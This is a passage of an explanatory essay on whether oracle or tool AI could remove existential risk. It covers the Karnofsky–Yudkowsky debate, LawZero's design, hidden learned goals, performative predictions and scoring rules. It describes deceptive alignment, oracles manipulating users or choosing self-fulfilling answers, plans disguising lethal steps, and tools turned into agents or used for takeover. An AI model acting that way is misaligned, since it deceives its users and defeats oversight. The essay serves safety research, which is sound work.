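# Could a tool AI eliminate existential risk? The properties it would need and how they could be verified

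## Tool AI and the claim that it would remove existential risk

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that gives information or plans on request but takes no action itself. People read its output and decide what to do. An oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since 2012, writers on AI safety have argued over whether developers could avoid existential risk from advanced AI by building oracles and other tools instead of systems that act.

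The usual example of a tool AI is a route planner, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, she ignores it and nothing happens. A self-driving car may run the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself, so it acts on any error before anyone has looked at the result.

The car is an agent, meaning a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. It brakes because braking prevents a collision. Whether a system is an agent depends on why it produces its outputs, whatever kind of outputs they are. Suppose a company tuned its route planner on sales records until the planner displayed whichever route brought the most drivers past the company's petrol stations. The planner would be an agent even though it only draws lines on a screen, because what drivers do after seeing a line determines which line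 it draws. Much of the argument over tool AI concerns whether a very capable question-answerer might turn out like this planner, and whether anyone could tell.

In 2008, before the proposal to build tool AI, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable agent reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Tool AI is attractive because a system without goals would have no such reason.

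### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of an organisation that warned about superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a section that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that the Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its user can but has no single quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone.

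Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two-step programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool prints a summary of what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well on P. A programmer can choose to build the tool whenever the calculation can be separated from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software left this choice open. IBM's Watson, for instance, could compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or simply list its top candidate answers with their scores.

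Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that a system might have to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool works from the data it has and can output a recommendation to collect more. Other people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code and becomes an agent in the process. He saw no reason why a tool could not go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, producing a new tool. If somebody racing for power built an agent anyway, he thought the remedy was security against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to wait for a theory of safe agents. He concluded that advanced AI in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode, which is a much weaker claim than that the risk would fall to zero.

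Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied later that year, largely about the printing step. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. Nobody can read that, and the full reasoning behind a plan for curing cancer would be even harder to read. So an advanced tool has to select one explanation out of many, using a rule its programmer supplies. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good results, it will select a false one whenever people would do better by believing it. If the rule favours explanations that leave the reader with accurate beliefs, the program must model the reader's mind and choose words for their effect on it. Under either rule, the tool chooses its output for the effects it will have, which is what made the petrol-station planner an agent. Yudkowsky also found the calculating step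 too simple. No planner can check every possible action, so the plan depends on the shortcuts in the search method as much as on P.

The point about explanations applies to a tool that composes its explanations. It does not apply to Google Maps, which draws every route with the same routine that a programmer fixed in advance. A designer could avoid most of the problem by restricting the tool to outputs that leave nothing to compose, such as a single probability, but people would then learn much less from each answer. The restriction would not remove the problem entirely, because even a single number can influence events.

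Karnofsky had also complained that the Institute's writers pictured an oracle as a hostile agent locked in a box. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle by its behaviour alone, as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition covers both a confined agent and a system without goals. They reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong rated a tool as only slightly safer than a free agent. He argued that developers might need to give a system goals during development, and that if they failed to remove every trace of those goals, the finished "tool" would pursue what was left of them through its users. He thought oracles were more sensible to study.

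Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tool AI alongside related designs in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, lists its "castes" in *Superintelligence 15* (2014): the oracle, the tool, the genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the sovereign, which acts on long-range objectives without waiting. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people would try to control them but hardly in what they could ultimately do. He also observed that someone might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. Gwern Branwen collects further difficulties from the same chapter in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay mainly about the economic pressure to turn tools into agents. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or favour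 changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. However, even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for some mathematical problems, because people can check the answers far more easily than they can find them.

Bostrom's argument against tools, as summarised in a SuperSummary study guide, was that a powerful tool's internal search could discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also suggested that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a system more predictable and transparent, since its designers would at least know where to look for its goals. This is the reverse of Karnofsky's view, and it has some force against a search whose workings nobody understands, but much less against Google Maps. The whole exchange was conceptual, because in 2014 nobody had a general question-answerer to examine.

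### How a question-answerer learns its answers

Karnofsky assumed that programmers would write the calculating step themselves. In the language models that now answer questions on almost any subject, training produces that step. These models contain billions of adjustable numbers. A training program presents an example, measures how badly the model did with a formula called the loss, adjusts the numbers to make the loss slightly smaller, and moves on to the next example. The finished model's behavior therefore depends heavily on what the loss measures.

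For a system that reports probabilities a common choice is the logarithmic loss, −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the system gave to what turned out to be the case. Suppose that statements of a certain sort are true with probability *p*, and that the system reports *q* for each of them. Its average loss is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

and the value of *q* that makes this smallest is *p* itself. With *p* at 0.7, a report of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average and a bolder report of 0.9 costs 0.76. Exaggeration in either direction costs more than the plain truth.

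In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system produces an output, a procedure scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, or reward, can depend on anything that happens after the output, including what a person does after reading it. A planner rewarded whenever a driver stopped for petrol would tend to become the petrol-station planner, even if no engineer intended that.

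Two terms from probability describe what a good answer would be. A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and the Bayesian posterior is the set that results from updating the prior on that evidence by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose one pump in ten is faulty, and an alarm goes off for 80 per cent of faulty pumps and 20 per cent of working ones. When the alarm goes off, the posterior probability of a fault is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent.

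A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the statements to which she gives a 70 per cent probability come true, and likewise for every other probability. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. Calibration is also an average, so a system could be wrong on all of a few rare and important questions without any visible effect on its record over a million ordinary ones.

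### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, has revived the idea of the oracle for systems that learn. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), LawZero's overview of its proposed design, describes agency as a matter of degree that rests on three pillars.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send messages and run code.

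Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred one. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss has no such preference on this account, because the loss only measures how well it matches what it observed. It does have one if its makers put double weight on one class. If the probability of "true" is *p* and "true" gets double weight, the classifier minimises its loss by reporting 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so it reports an even chance as 67 per cent. A model that only predicts human text likewise has no goals as a predictor. Developers can easily give it some through reinforcement learning, further training to follow instructions, or a scaffold, which is program code that calls the model repeatedly and connects its outputs to memory, tools or actions.

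Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from what one knows.

Fornasiere and colleagues consider a system agentic to the extent that it combines high intelligence, broad affordances and strong goal-directedness, and they expect that removing any one of these would substantially reduce the danger. A highly intelligent system cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and if it has no goals, it has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular end. LawZero therefore aims to raise intelligence while keeping affordances narrow and goal-directedness low.

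In these terms, Karnofsky proposed limiting the AI's affordances by replacing "execute" with "display", and more or less assumed that it would lack goals, as existing software does. Yudkowsky replied that what the system displays could still be goal-directed. LawZero treats limiting affordances and removing goals as separate engineering problems, which seems right. But no useful oracle fully reaches either of the two reassuring cases. Somebody reads its answers, so it has at least one affordance, and that reader may be powerful, such as a general or a finance minister. If agency comes in degrees, a low degree gives a low risk at best, and anyone who claims that tool AI "eliminates" the risk needs to argue how low is low enough for a system far more intelligent than its users.

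### What "eliminates existential risk" could mean

The claim that a tool AI would remove existential risk can mean any of three things. The system claim is that the tool AI will not itself cause an existential catastrophe. The use claim is that nobody can cause one by using its answers or building on it. The world claim is that having the tool AI brings existential risk from all AI, including other people's agents, close to zero.

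An example separates the system claim from the use claim. Imagine an oracle that has no preferences about the world and always reports its best estimate. A man with laboratory training who wants to kill as many people as possible asks it which changes to a known virus would make the virus spread faster without making it less deadly. The oracle answers correctly and does nothing more. It has deceived nobody and pursued no plan, so the system claim is still true, but the use claim is false. Greater honesty and accuracy make matters worse here, because a mistaken answer would have spoiled the man's plan.

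The developers can add a guardrail, a filter that withholds an answer when its estimated probability of harm is too high. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse their system even though it lacks agency, and they propose restricting access and having another instance of the same system screen the questions. The use claim then depends on the filter and on who holds a copy of the model, rather than on the oracle's own properties. The claim also has to cover people who build with the oracle. Karnofsky's two-step program shows how little a user has to add to make an agent. A user who writes a loop that asks the oracle for the best action, carries it out, reports the result and asks again has an agent, whatever the oracle itself is like.

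Even if nobody could misuse the oracle or build on it, a different laboratory could still train an agent from scratch. Supporters of the world claim therefore have to show that the tool would help people stop other people's agents. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he assumes that somebody will eventually build a dangerous agent, and he hopes that by then superintelligent services for detecting anomalies, planning strategy and designing weapons will help humans contain it. They may, but only if people have the right services running in time, believe the warnings and act on them faster than the agent acts. Because a tool leaves action to people, no fact about the tool alone could establish the world claim.

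### Having a property and having evidence of it

Tests may seem to confirm a property that a system lacks, and a system may have a property that nobody can verify. Suppose one oracle always reports its best estimate, and a second does the same except when an honest answer would lead its developers to replace it. The developers ask both oracles the same ten thousand questions, none of which happens to involve replacement, and get identical answers.

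These ten thousand answers don't help the developers tell which oracle they have built. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the evidence. The answers were equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is one. If the developers started out at nine to one that they had built the honest oracle, they are still at nine to one. The test does count against any oracle that lies about chemistry or arithmetic. But to improve on nine to one, the developers need evidence that would differ between these two oracles. They could get it from a question about replacement that the second oracle would not recognise as a test, from a look at the computation behind the answers, or from a proof that the training could not have produced the exception.

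## The properties required, and the failures they answer

Engineers who certify reactors or aircraft often begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways the machine could cause an accident, trace each one step by step, and ask what properties the machine would need to interrupt the sequence. The same method works for a question-answering AI. Such a system could contribute to an existential catastrophe in at least eight ways, and each calls for a different property. Nobody has shown that this list is complete, so a system with all eight properties could still fail in a way nobody has thought of.

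### Acting through the answer

The shortest route to harm is through the system's output, when a machine carries out an answer before anybody has judged it. A model that prints its answers on a screen can do very little by itself. If somebody adds a script that passes the answers to a command line, the model can do whatever the command line can do, although nothing inside the model has changed. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) therefore separates goal-directed control from access to an environment, and counts a system as agentic if it has either. This standard is looser than LawZero's, which looks for goals, intelligence and affordances together, but it suits this route because a mistake can do damage if a machine executes it, even with no goal behind it.

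Bounded affordances close the route. This property requires a complete list of what the output can affect, with nothing else reachable. Restricting a system to the internet is a poor bound because, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leader of an organisation could now do her whole job remotely. The form of the output matters too. A system that gives a probability rounded to a whole per cent has 101 possible outputs, while one that writes a thousand words from a vocabulary of ten thousand has 10^4000. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the rest include a great many persuasive arguments and programs with hidden flaws. The system breaks its bounds if it affects anything except through a person who reads the answer, for instance by sending a request to another computer.

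Even a perfect bound on what an AI can do directly leaves it able to influence the people who read its output. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that an oracle in a persistent world is still an agent whose actions are pieces of text. That seems too strong if the oracle's answers don't depend on the effects they will have, but somebody then has to show that they don't.

### Goals that nobody specified

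A system that prefers some outcomes to others can use its answers to push events toward them, even if its affordances are narrow. Training could produce such a preference without a programmer putting it there, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. A training program is also an optimiser, because it searches for parameter settings that give a model a low loss. The model it finds is usually more like the bottle cap. But if searching is a good way to get a low loss, training may find a model that runs its own search,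 with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, and a plainer name is inner optimiser.

Programmers write the loss but not the inner objective, which survives only because it led to good scores on the training examples. Suppose a system learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training record would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, it might navigate competently to the vase. Evolution is a looser analogy, since it selected human brains for spreading genes, yet people sometimes decide not to have children.

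In an oracle, this failure would begin when training produces an inner optimiser whose objective concerns the outside world. Accurate answers happen to serve that objective throughout training. After release, someone asks a question to which a slanted answer would serve it better, so the system gives one, and people act on it. In the worst variant, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the inner optimiser models the loss and scores well on it purely as a means to its own objective, so its record looks perfect until a false answer would serve that objective better.

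The required property is disinterest, meaning that no preference among outcomes influences the answers. If two situations have identical evidence about a question, and the answer can't affect the thing asked about, a disinterested system gives exactly the same probability in both, even if the answer's other consequences differ. For example, when an engineer asks whether a valve is sound, the probability is the same whether the report will be filed away or will decide if the AI project keeps its funding.

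A preference for accuracy would also be a violation if it covered future answers, because it would give the system a reason to steer users towards easy questions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never sacrifices the accuracy of one to make later ones easier.

LawZero tries to produce disinterest through training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be consequence-invariant, so that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Such training doesn't directly favor goals, although a predictor could still acquire one by accident. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Under a prior that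 halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of description, an agenda that adds ten bits makes the theory 1,024 times less probable.

This argument is encouraging, but it concerns ideal Bayesian reasoning over written-out theories, which a real network only approximates. A general search procedure can also be a fairly short program. Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces inner optimisers were very poorly understood. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed as a concern an inner optimiser hidden in the network's weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

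### Whether capability requires goals

Some critics doubt that a very capable system could be disinterested at all. Recall isn't enough to answer a hard question, such as how to build a much better battery, so the system has to break the problem up, decide what to try, identify what information it lacks and abandon dead ends. These critics consider that process to be goal pursuit already, and they expect training on hard questions to keep producing it because it works on nearly everything. A small change could then lead the system to use the same abilities to pursue goals in the outside world.

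The usual reply is that modelling an agent differs from being one. A detective can predict where a poisoner will strike next without wishing to poison anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest predictor can likewise forecast planning and deception, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing its answers to bring about those effects.

A strong oracle will probably contain some kind of search, as the objection says. A program looking for a short proof is an optimiser under the 2019 definition. But its objective is about strings of symbols, and Hubinger and colleagues worried most about objectives that extend to the real world. The critics have not shown that training must turn the first kind of objective into the second.

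The reply that modelling an agent is different from being one is weaker for systems that write prose than for systems that output probabilities. If a model composes text by predicting what some agent would write, the reader receives that agent's words, including any manipulation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say that a purely predictive model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, except when it is predicting an agent that would. They compare relying on such a model to trusting a man who is doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

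A language model's performance in training can't show whether it is an agent. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues listed several things a model might be internally, including a loose bundle of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent maximising its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Any of these could do well in training. There is also no agreed definition of a goal to check a network against. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such definitions, describes one approach that writes a goal as a probability distribution. Under this approach, updating a belief and choosing an action both minimise quantities built from surprise. If the approach is right, a predictor and an agent may run very similar calculations, and an inspector could have trouble finding the part of the network that is the goal.

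A related worry is that competitive systems must run experiments, search databases and adapt as they go. The 2026 paper proposes putting that activity into scaffold code that people can read, and letting the predictor call a tool only to reduce its error on the current question. This design seems reasonable, though it means that the system as a whole will sometimes be an agent. The best-known successes of systems without goals, such as predicting protein structures, are narrow. A general question-answerer without goals of its own could plausibly match agents on all kinds of tasks, but nobody has demonstrated this.

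### False answers and self-fulfilling ones

A false answer can be disastrous even if no hidden goal produced it. For example, a government might ask whether an experiment could cause irreversible harm, and go ahead because the system wrongly answers that it could not. The error might come from imitation, since a model trained to continue human text learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge. It might also come from training on human approval, which favours answers that people like to hear.

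The properties needed here are honesty and calibration. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that the answer depends on the evidence and the prior, not on the effects it would have. To discourage imitation, their design records a sentence from a source as "this author claimed X" and separately estimates whether X is true. An honest system in this sense can still make mistakes, and their safety guarantee does not cover harm from those mistakes.

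Calibration matters most for small probabilities, but training improves it least there. Suppose the true chance of disaster is one in 100,000 and the system reports one in ten million. Under the logarithmic loss, this understatement raises the expected loss by about 0.00004. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 raises it roughly four thousand times as much. Yet because of the understatement, a government willing to accept a risk of one in a million would proceed when it should have stopped.

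A system is poorly calibrated if its estimates for some class of questions, such as rare disasters, are consistently too high or too low. It is dishonest if it reports anything other than its best estimate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a sports pundit who deliberately understates his confidence to protect his reputation. Detecting this in a machine requires some access to its best estimate, and getting that access is the problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

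Sometimes more than one answer is both honest and calibrated. Suppose an oracle with a large audience is asked how likely a petrol shortage is next week. It could correctly announce 5 per cent, because then nobody would hoard, or 90 per cent, because then everybody would. The choice between these answers determines how likely the shortage is, though neither answer is false. A system with a hidden preference could exploit every such question to influence events without lying.

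The remedy is a selection rule that people fix in advance and publish. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria, such as preferring the safer answer. Under the 2025 proposal, the question would instead be about an imagined world in which the answer has no influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes returning a whole set of answers instead of picking one. Preferring the safer answer does select outputs for their effects, but people wrote that rule and others can object to it. The violation to look for is a choice that the published rule doesn't account for.

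Questions with impossible premises leave a similar gap. The probability of one thing given another is a ratio, and if the premise has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0, so any number fits. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would reject such questions.

### Plans that leave things out

Many people would want plans from a tool AI, and a plan can do harm through consequences that its description omits. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that is asked for a way to prevent human suffering and considers the plan "First, kill Abdul. Then kill Beatrice. Then kill Claude", and so on through the human race. An agent could start on this at once, but a tool could not usefully propose it, because people would grow suspicious and stop after the first couple of murders.

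Armstrong saw a danger in this. If plans that people would abandon score badly, the plans that score well are those that people would not abandon, or at least not until too late. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that killing everyone scores 100 on the measure of reduced suffering, and that people have one chance in a thousand of carrying out the plan if it is stated openly. Its expected score is 0.1. The same plan broken into harmless-looking steps, such as funding a laboratory or running a certain program, might have a 90 per cent chance of completion and an expected score of 90. A plan to cure diseases, worth 60 with a 95 per cent chance of completion, has an expected score of 57. The disguised plan to kill everyone scores highest, even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone. Armstrong added that the best plans would usually use the most powerful resource available, the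 AI itself, so they would tend to free it or keep people coming back to it.

All of this assumes that the tool scores a plan by what would happen once people had seen it. If it instead scores a plan by what would happen if people carried it out to the end, the open killing scores 100, the same as its disguised version, and disguise gains nothing. A designer should clearly prefer the second method because it removes the pressure towards seductive plans. But it doesn't make the tool mention side effects, and a reader who sees only a list of computer commands can miss a great deal.

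So the tool must also disclose consequences. It can't list them all, so it must include the important ones. It fails if it leaves out something it considered reasonably likely that would have changed the reader's decision. Armstrong doubted that anyone could write a good rule for this. If the rule is that people in the future should agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewires their minds could satisfy it. People also can't easily choose between sample summaries, because they don't know what is being summarized.

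A partial solution is to ask an honest oracle separate questions about the plan, such as how likely following it is to kill more than a thousand people. Each answer is a single number. But somebody has to think of the right questions, and people won't know to ask about side effects they don't foresee.

### True answers in the wrong hands

An accurate answer about how to alter a virus, for example, can help someone kill a huge number of people. The developers defend against this with a guardrail and limits on access. Safety rules are often vague, so Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail treat an answer as harmful if it violates any plausible reading of the rule.

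The guardrail's threshold has to be very low. If each released answer is allowed to carry a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, a billion answers could cause a thousand serious harms. Even one harm that could end civilisation is too many, so the guardrail has to rely on very small probabilities, which training calibrates worst. The guardrail also fails if a user gets a dangerous question past it by splitting the question into parts that look harmless separately, or if someone obtains a copy of the model and deletes the filter. Limits on access may not last either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) observes that building one oracle would presumably be evidence that others could exist.

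Misuse of this kind could grow into a campaign to take over the world even if the system makes no plans of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes existentially dangerous when it combines advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness, which is a realistic grasp of what gaining power would make possible. But the people using a system can supply the planning and strategic awareness. For example, an intelligence agency could have a system that is better than any human at breaking into networks and swaying opinion, but never starts anything by itself. Its officers would choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to lie low, keep outsiders from noticing, and run more copies as their power grew. If they gained permanent control of everyone else, humanity would have lost its future, even though the AI was only a tool. This has already happened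 on a small scale with Stuxnet, a computer worm that had no goals but wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges because the people behind it did the planning.

The officers and the machine together form an agent, so the danger still comes from agency, but the developer didn't remove it by taking the goals out of the machine. Relying on people does make catastrophe harder to bring about, because they can direct only so many operations, they have to communicate, and any of them might talk to a journalist. Catastrophe is still clearly possible without an agentic AI, so the use claim doesn't follow from the machine having no goals. How likely catastrophe is depends on how much judgement the officers can delegate.

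### Turning the tool into an agent

The officers can delegate much of it if they convert the tool into an agent. One way is to build a scaffold that repeatedly asks the tool for actions, and Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that users might do this inadvertently. Their design keeps no memory between questions, but a scaffold can supply memory by pasting earlier exchanges into each new question. The other way is for anyone who holds the model's weights to train it further on the results of its actions. According to the 2026 paper, its safety argument does not cover such retraining.

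Strict resistance to conversion looks unattainable for a general oracle, because any system that can identify which of several actions would work best can serve as the planning part of an agent. Developers can make conversion harder by guarding the weights, watching for long chains of related questions and refusing some requests to rank actions. Under a workable standard, the property fails if an outsider can get a dangerous agent much more easily with the tool than without it. Whether a tool meets this standard depends as much on the developer's security as on the model.

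### Agents that other people build

The last route doesn't involve the tool at all. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents began hacking the site Hugging Face, and *Math for AI safety* reports that another AI agent, not a human, had given them the goal. A perfectly safe oracle in another laboratory would have made no difference unless somebody had used it to foresee or stop the attack.

The tool must be useful in the sense that having it lowers the risk from other people's agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways it could do this. It could screen an agent's proposed actions, if it is at least as capable as the agent. It could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. And if it supplied most of the benefits people want from agents, governments might find it easier to agree to restrict agents. But Bengio and colleagues also allow that humanity may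 need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. In that case, the tool would be a step towards safety but could not provide it alone.

A tool could also make matters worse, because a tool that gives better answers to scientific questions also gives better answers about how to build agents. The property fails if the tool speeds up other people's dangerous projects more than it helps those who oppose them.

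### What each property supports

The table lists each property with the claim it mainly supports and the evidence that could bear on it. Honesty has the widest reach because guardrails, disclosure and warnings about other agents all rely on honest estimates.

| Route to catastrophe | Property | Claim served | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action through outputs | Bounded affordances | System | Verification of the surrounding program; observation of deployed systems |
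| A learned goal that nobody specified | Disinterest | System | Proofs about training; inspection of internals; tests that vary what an answer would bring about |
| False or slanted answers | Honesty and calibration | System, and indirectly use and world | Tests against known outcomes; inspection of internals; proofs about the training objective |
| Choice among self-fulfilling answers | Selection rule fixed in advance | System | Mathematical results; verification that the program follows the rule |
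| Plans with unstated side effects | Disclosure of consequences | System | Tests with planted side effects; trials with human users |
| True answers that enable mass harm | Guardrail and access limits | Use | Adversarial tests; trials of users with and without the tool; records of misuse |
| Conversion into an agent | Resistance to conversion | Use | Deliberate attempts at conversion; security audits; observation of deployed systems |
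| Other people's agents | Usefulness in reducing that risk | World | Trials with defenders; observation of deployed systems |

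## Answers that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a route planner that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. An oracle that people consult on important matters will often make performative predictions, because people ask in order to act on the answer. As with the petrol shortage, the oracle may then have several honest answers to choose from.

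Suppose that if the oracle announces a probability *p*, the event happens with probability *f*(*p*). The answer is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct once everybody has heard it. Mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point of *f*.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. He supposes that

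*f*(*p*) = *p* − (25/36)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(3*p* + 1),

which gives these values:

| Announced probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but 0.8 is unstable. The oracle could announce a probability, recalculate it after seeing how people respond, announce the new figure, and repeat. The figure would fall to 0.1 if it started at 0.79 and rise to 0.9 if it started at 0.81.

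Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can falsify them, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were the first to show, in the 1950s, that a public forecast can be correct. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), they showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a yes-or-no event, the actual probability can't be below an announced probability of 0 or above an announced probability of 1, so if *f* is continuous, the two must be equal for some announcement.

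People sometimes make even an arbitrary prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people made repeated choices while an AI predicted what they would choose. The AI never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because people changed their behaviour.

### What accuracy scores reward

Suppose that training scores the founder's oracle by squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The expected loss is

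(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first term measures how wrong the announcement is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. Unlike a weather forecaster, the founder's oracle can change the second term. All three self-consistent answers make the first term zero, and their expected losses are 0.09 at 0.1, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. The two more extreme answers therefore score better than 0.8 and tie with each other, although 0.1 means the start-up will probably fail and 0.9 means it will probably succeed. An oracle with a slight hidden preference for failed start-ups could announce 0.1 every time without worsening its score.

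An answer that isn't self-consistent gets the best score. If the oracle announces 0, the actual probability is 0.05 and so is the expected loss. Announcing 1 does equally well. Under the logarithmic loss, announcing 0 would bring an infinite loss if the start-up succeeded. The best announcement under that loss is about 0.975, which makes the actual probability about 0.944. The choice between two standard formulas could therefore decide whether the start-up survives, although both reward honesty when a forecast can't affect the event.

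Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this problem is typical. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest probability gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They proved that for any smooth rule of this kind, and for *f* drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. The result excludes answers at the edges, such as 0 and 1. The founder's case shows why the problem arises, since lowering the answer from 0.1 to 0.09 adds only about 0.00003 to the oracle's expected loss through inaccuracy but subtracts about 0.004 by making the event more predictable.

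For yes-or-no events, a designer can get around this by choosing a different scoring rule. If the designer knows a limit on how strongly announcements affect the event, some rule makes the best-scoring answer as close to self-consistent as the designer likes. But such a rule penalizes equal errors very unequally. Suppose moving the announcement by one percentage point moves the actual probability by at most one point, and the designer tolerates an error of about 0.01. Under the rule in the proof, a small misreport near two-thirds is then penalized about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near a half. A network trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any rule this accurate must have penalties that vary exponentially.

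Such a rule still selects one of the self-consistent answers. The rule in the proof would favour an answer of about 0.9 for the founder's success, but about 0.9 for failure if she asked instead how likely she was to fail. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

These theorems concern an expert that knows *f* and chooses its report to get the best expected score. Developers can use them to identify scores that reward manipulation, but not to determine whether a particular network has learned to manipulate, because the network may not know *f* and may not be choosing its answers for the score.

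An oracle could also improve its prediction while treating the world's response as given. At each step it changes its answer to the probability that its last answer produced, which is the procedure that went from 0.79 to 0.1. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines such oracles and suggests that training on historical data could produce them. Once the procedure settles, their answers are self-consistent. Which answer they reach depends on the starting figure and not on any preference for predictable events, so whoever sets that figure can choose what happens to the founder.

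### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A more drastic remedy is to ensure that an answer can never earn a reward through its effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed one version, the counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. After the oracle writes its answer, a random device occasionally triggers an erasure. Nobody then reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the prediction. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only afterwards.

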